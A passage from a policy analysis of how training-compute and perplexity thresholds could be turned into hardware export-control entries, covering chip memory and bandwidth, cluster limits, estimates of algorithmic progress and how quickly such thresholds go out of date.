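Memory capacity therefore hardly constrains the run. Spread evenly over 32,500 chips, 15 TB is less than half a gigabyte per chip, and even with 180 copies each chip needs only about 10 GB, which gaming cards and laptops have. An entry for memory capacity derived from 10²⁶ FLOP would cover most modern computers.

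Memory capacity can matter more for an isolated group of chips. The 128 H100s in Scher and Thiergart's proposal have about 10 TB of memory, which is ample for serving the example model but not enough to train it in the usual way. Chips with twice the memory would remove this obstacle.

Memory bandwidth matters more, because a chip that waits for data performs fewer operations in 90 days. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, an H100 working on 8-bit numbers must perform about 300 multiply-adds for every byte it moves to or from memory, or its arithmetic units sit idle. Multiplying large matrices makes this easy, because the chip can use each number many times after fetching it once. Square matrices are large enough if they have at least about 900 rows and columns.

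Training runs usually do more than enough arithmetic per number moved to keep memory from being the bottleneck. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each chip used to train Falcon-180B, a large language model, multiplied a 12,288 × 6,144 matrix by a 6,144 × 2,048 matrix, or about 1,365 multiplications for each number moved. For an H100 doing the same work in 8-bit arithmetic, memory would become the bottleneck only if its bandwidth fell from 3,350 GB/s to roughly 730 GB/s, a reduction by a factor of about 4.6.

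The 730 GB/s figure assumes perfect reuse of every number and leaves out several steps that need more data for each calculation, so a real chip would need faster memory. The figure also depends on how the developer divides the model. But it shows that bandwidth is much closer than capacity to limiting the run, with a surplus of less than fivefold for bandwidth and nearly 180-fold for capacity.

A bandwidth entry is easier to justify if the aim is to limit the use of models as well as their training. Nvidia's H20 was useful despite its slow arithmetic because it had fast memory. Epoch AI now measures hardware for running models by its memory and links as well as its operations per second. It estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit processing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A training threshold counts operations, so a drafter who derives every entry from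 it will miss much of this growth.

### Which figures belong on a list of parts

Calculating a cluster's total processing rate from a training threshold requires assuming a training duration, a utilisation and a number format. Every other hardware figure requires further assumptions.

| Quantity | Result for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | Further assumptions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Processing rate of a cluster | 514 million TPP | None beyond duration, utilisation and number format |
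| Processing rate of one chip | About 5,100 TPP | The most chips a buyer could assemble |
| Traffic between groups of chips | Well below 270 GB/s per copy | Model size, batch size, group size and the traffic that serving requires |
| Memory capacity | Too low to be useful | Bytes per parameter and number of copies |
| Memory bandwidth | At least 730 GB/s per chip | How the developer divides the calculation |

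The processing rate is therefore best suited to a rule on clusters. Such a rule adds up the chips a buyer has, so it doesn't depend on a guess about how many the buyer can obtain. The American limit on computing for Chinese customers works this way, although its threshold of 12 million TPP is only about 1/43 of the example's total. A cluster of 32,500 H100s would also be hard to hide, because it would draw more than 30 megawatts, about three times the power draw at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite searches to work.

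A chip entry is still useful alongside a cluster rule. Inspectors can only add up chips they know about, and requiring a licence for each fast chip gives them a record of where the chips went. For that purpose, the entry has to cover the chips that a buyer would most likely choose for a large cluster and leave out enough others to keep the number of licences manageable. It does not have to mark the point at which a chip becomes dangerous. Officials can set the figure by looking at the products on sale, as the Americans did with the A100, but they should then defend it as a way of keeping records, not as the result of a calculation from 10²⁶.

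Limits on links also belong mainly in a cluster rule, because the same network card can connect copies of a model or the computers in an office. The exception would be chips that a manufacturer permanently joins into small sets and prevents from exchanging data quickly with any others. The limit would then be a property of the product, and a customs officer could check it before export. Scher and Thiergart prefer to set the limit in network equipment, because data centres can add this equipment to chips they already own and change the limit later. They acknowledge that a government that left the agreement could remove the equipment just as easily.

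## Whether a training threshold keeps its meaning as AI methods improve

The missile regime's impulse figure has lasted because physics sets a minimum impulse for delivering a given payload. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for AI training. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, so a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train this year may take far less in a few years. A chip entry derived from 10²⁶ FLOP would then let through hardware that could train the models its drafters wanted to prevent.

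### How fast the required compute is falling

Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better training data contribute to it as well as better algorithms. They usually express it as the factor by which the training compute for a fixed capability falls each year, and their estimates differ enormously:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts it at about 1.6-fold, holding the training data and the size of the model fixed.
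- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, from a 2024 study.
- In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrives at about sixtyfold for reaching a capability level that an earlier model had already reached.

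There is little data on how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling, because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks go out of date before anyone can measure a long trend. A common method is to pick a capability level, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Each line has only a few models, so the estimates vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports reductions from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, and calls the method quite unreliable. A critic in the discussion under the MIRI post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* accepted falls of 16- to 26-fold for benchmark scores but thought the method overstated real progress.

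A control list is meant to stop a second developer from doing what a first has done, so catching up still matters most. The second developer can train on text generated by the first developer's model, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the original's training compute. A cautious drafter would therefore assume a yearly gain of more than threefold.

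The price of using a model is separate from the cost of training one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Part of that drop comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers, and without them it is about threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this threefold figure with two others, and all three imply that the cost halves every six to eight months. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the threefold figure is based on the cost of running models, not training them.

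Algorithmic progress might also slow under a strict limit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to the move to the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and to a better balance between model size and training text. Both changes yield larger gains at larger scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress may amount to only a 20-fold gain, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold overall. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that progress would have looked much smaller if compute had not grown. If so, a treaty that held every training run below 10²⁴ FLOP would also slow the decline in the compute needed for a given capability.

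That would be good news for drafters, but it rests mainly on experiments with at most 10¹⁸ FLOP. Ho also points out that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

### What this does to a chip entry

If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer can reach the capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP with a ninth as much compute, about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In the earlier example, a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days needed 32,500 H100s, or 100,000 chips of about 5,140 TPP each. Reaching the same capability in 90 days would now take about 3,600 H100s, or 100,000 chips of about 570 TPP each.

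| Assumed yearly gain | Training compute needed after two years | H100s for a 90-day run | Entry for one chip (TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | 5,140 |
| 1.6-fold | 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 12,700 | 2,010 |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,600 | 570 |
| Tenfold | 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 | 51 |

An entry at 570 TPP covers ordinary graphics cards, and one at 51 covers phones. A processor that does 10 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a modest rate for a recent phone, has a TPP of 80.

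The ceiling of 100,000 chips won't stay fixed either. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. If money limits the buyer, the entry has to fall about 15-fold in two years, to 340 TPP.

In the 1990s, officials kept raising their computer limits because fast machines became ordinary goods. AI chips are also becoming faster and more common, but the training threshold needed to prevent a given capability is falling as methods improve.

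A threshold meant to single out the leading models, whatever they can do, must instead rise over time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to rise to 2.5 × 10²⁷ in two years to keep singling out those runs, whereas it would have to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ to keep preventing one particular capability. These figures differ by a factor of 225, and the AI laws that use such a threshold seldom make clear which purpose it serves.

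### Perplexity as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI developers share perplexity, a measure closer to what a model can do, as a basis for safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers already track this loss during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

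On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed a proposal for developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

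Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it improves when pretraining methods improve, whereas a count of operations does not reflect the change. For this reason, an employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

OpenAI also published the log-perplexity (the loss) of 13 of its models on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

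If better methods explain the change, a compute threshold chosen in 2025 is going out of date much faster than the older estimates imply. But loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so the sevenfold figure does not isolate algorithmic progress. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the more mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. That seems plausible for a single company's data, and it would mean that the new rate is partly a one-off.

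The acceleration also does not appear in two broader measures of capability. METR has suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes this explanation as a hypothesis.

### What perplexity leaves out

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

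Pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. The same report says GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 also have roughly equal losses, despite a 22-point gap in their scores.

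Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make the loss worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, even if the model is extremely capable. They think auditors with access to the code and training data would catch anything this crude. A new way of dividing text into tokens, or a training goal other than predicting the next token, would be a harder case because a developer might have honest reasons for the change.

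The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 6.9 points a year at fixed perplexity. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so a cap would have slowed progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed models, especially if a cap gave developers a reason to put all their effort into improvements it didn't limit.

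A training compute threshold can count reinforcement learning, as California's does, but not the computation that a finished model uses to answer. Reasoning models use more of this computation because they write out many intermediate steps before they reply. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier memory example uses 1.4 × 10¹³ operations on a 100-token answer and a hundred times as many on a 10,000-token one. The longer answer may be far better, but the model's training compute is the same.

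These omissions are large. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks, and GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived.

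### Why hardware entries have to start from compute

A licensing officer decides whether to approve a chip months or years before anyone trains a model on it, so the officer can't use the model's perplexity or test scores. The model's training compute is also unknown at that point, but the officer can calculate an upper limit on it from the number of chips, their speed and the time available.

| Yardstick | When developers know it | Better pretraining methods | Reinforcement learning | Extra computation at use | Gives a hardware figure |
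|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Missed | Counted if the rule says so | Missed | Yes, with assumptions |
| Perplexity | After pretraining, or roughly by forecast | Counted | Missed | Missed | Only through compute |
| Tested capability | After training | Counted | Counted | Counted if testers allow for it | No |

Developers know roughly how loss falls as compute grows, so a drafter could estimate the compute needed to reach a perplexity limit and convert that into chips. The conversion holds only for one set of methods. If a new method reaches the same perplexity with a third of the compute, the perplexity limit is as good as before, but the chip entry derived from it is three times too high. Setting the threshold in perplexity instead of compute therefore improves the rule for developers but doesn't make the hardware figures last longer.

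### A first filter, or a rule that defeats itself

The usual defence of compute thresholds is that regulators need them only to select models for closer review. Most companies never come near 10²⁶ FLOP, so regulators can concentrate on testing a few models. On this view, crossing the threshold is grounds for review, as matching the control-list entry was for Iraq's aluminium tubes. The threshold will increasingly miss small, capable models, so regulators also need some power to examine models below it.

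Hardware limits can also preserve a lead, even when they can't prevent a capability. Ho explains that researchers multiply training compute by the efficiency of the methods to get "effective compute". Suppose one country can manage training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP and another 10²⁵, and both use the same methods. If those methods become three times as efficient each year, then after two years the second country has almost as much effective compute as the first started with, but the first still has ten times as much as the second. This is somewhat reassuring for a government competing with a rival, but not for anyone who thinks the first country's original model was already too dangerous.

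Critics argue that hardware thresholds are self-defeating. They say that as methods improve, the thresholds have to fall until they cover goods that nobody can license or track, and that scarce hardware gives developers a reason to find more efficient methods. People often cite DeepSeek as an example of the second problem, but companies with plenty of chips also gain from saving computation, so DeepSeek's example doesn't show that the controls caused the savings.

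Larsen and colleagues raise a related problem with limits on perplexity. Developers can keep discovering better methods that they are not allowed to use at full scale, and if someone steals those methods or a government lifts the limit, progress could jump most of the way back to the old trend. The same would happen under a limit on compute. They still consider the delay worthwhile unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time did good, and they support a perplexity cap despite its faults. They would also like to limit research on pretraining methods. That would address the cause of the problem, but a method can be shared in a few pages of text, which makes it much harder to control than a chip.

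The objection that controls defeat themselves is largely right for a control-list entry on chips that is meant to block a fixed capability for many years. It is much less convincing for a rule on large clusters, because such a rule can delay a capability by a few years or preserve a lead without restricting graphics cards.

### Keeping the figures up to date

Scheduled review is the familiar way to keep thresholds current, and nuclear suppliers review theirs every year. If AI methods improve threefold a year, a threshold that is right on the day of one review will be three times too high by the next. Drafters could keep the error within a factor of about 1.7 in either direction by initially setting the threshold that much too low. If methods improve tenfold a year, the same approach still leaves an error of more than threefold. National lawmaking adds further delay, and the American chip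 entry still uses the TPP limits of October 2023.

A technical body with delegated powers, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, could lower the threshold faster. It would need to know how much compute recent models took and how good they were, which developers rarely disclose; OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves were exceptions. Each reduction would also bring more owners of ordinary hardware under the rule, so governments would probably insist on a vote before making one permanent.

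An automatic formula that divides the threshold by a fixed factor every year avoids the vote, but somebody still has to choose the factor. Over three years, the threshold would have to be divided by about 4 if methods improve 1.6-fold a year and by 1,000 if they improve tenfold a year, and the evidence does not rule out either rate. A formula could instead tie the threshold to the smallest training run known to have reached a certain test score, but developers can train for the test, and the run that matters most may be secret.

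Unlike the 1990s proposals to index computer limits, a formula of this kind would lower the limit over time, towards clusters too small for inspectors to find. The table starts from the 32,500 H100s in the 10²⁶ example and shows how long it would take, at each rate of progress, for that number to fall to 10,000, where satellite detection seems feasible, and to 16, the number in MIRI's draft.

| Yearly gain | Time until 10,000 H100s are enough | Time until 16 H100s are enough |
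|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.5 years | 16 years |
| Threefold | 13 months | 7 years |
| Tenfold | 6 months | 3.3 years |

An annual review could keep pace with the slowest of these rates, but at the fastest rate the cluster would already be too small for satellites to find by the first review.
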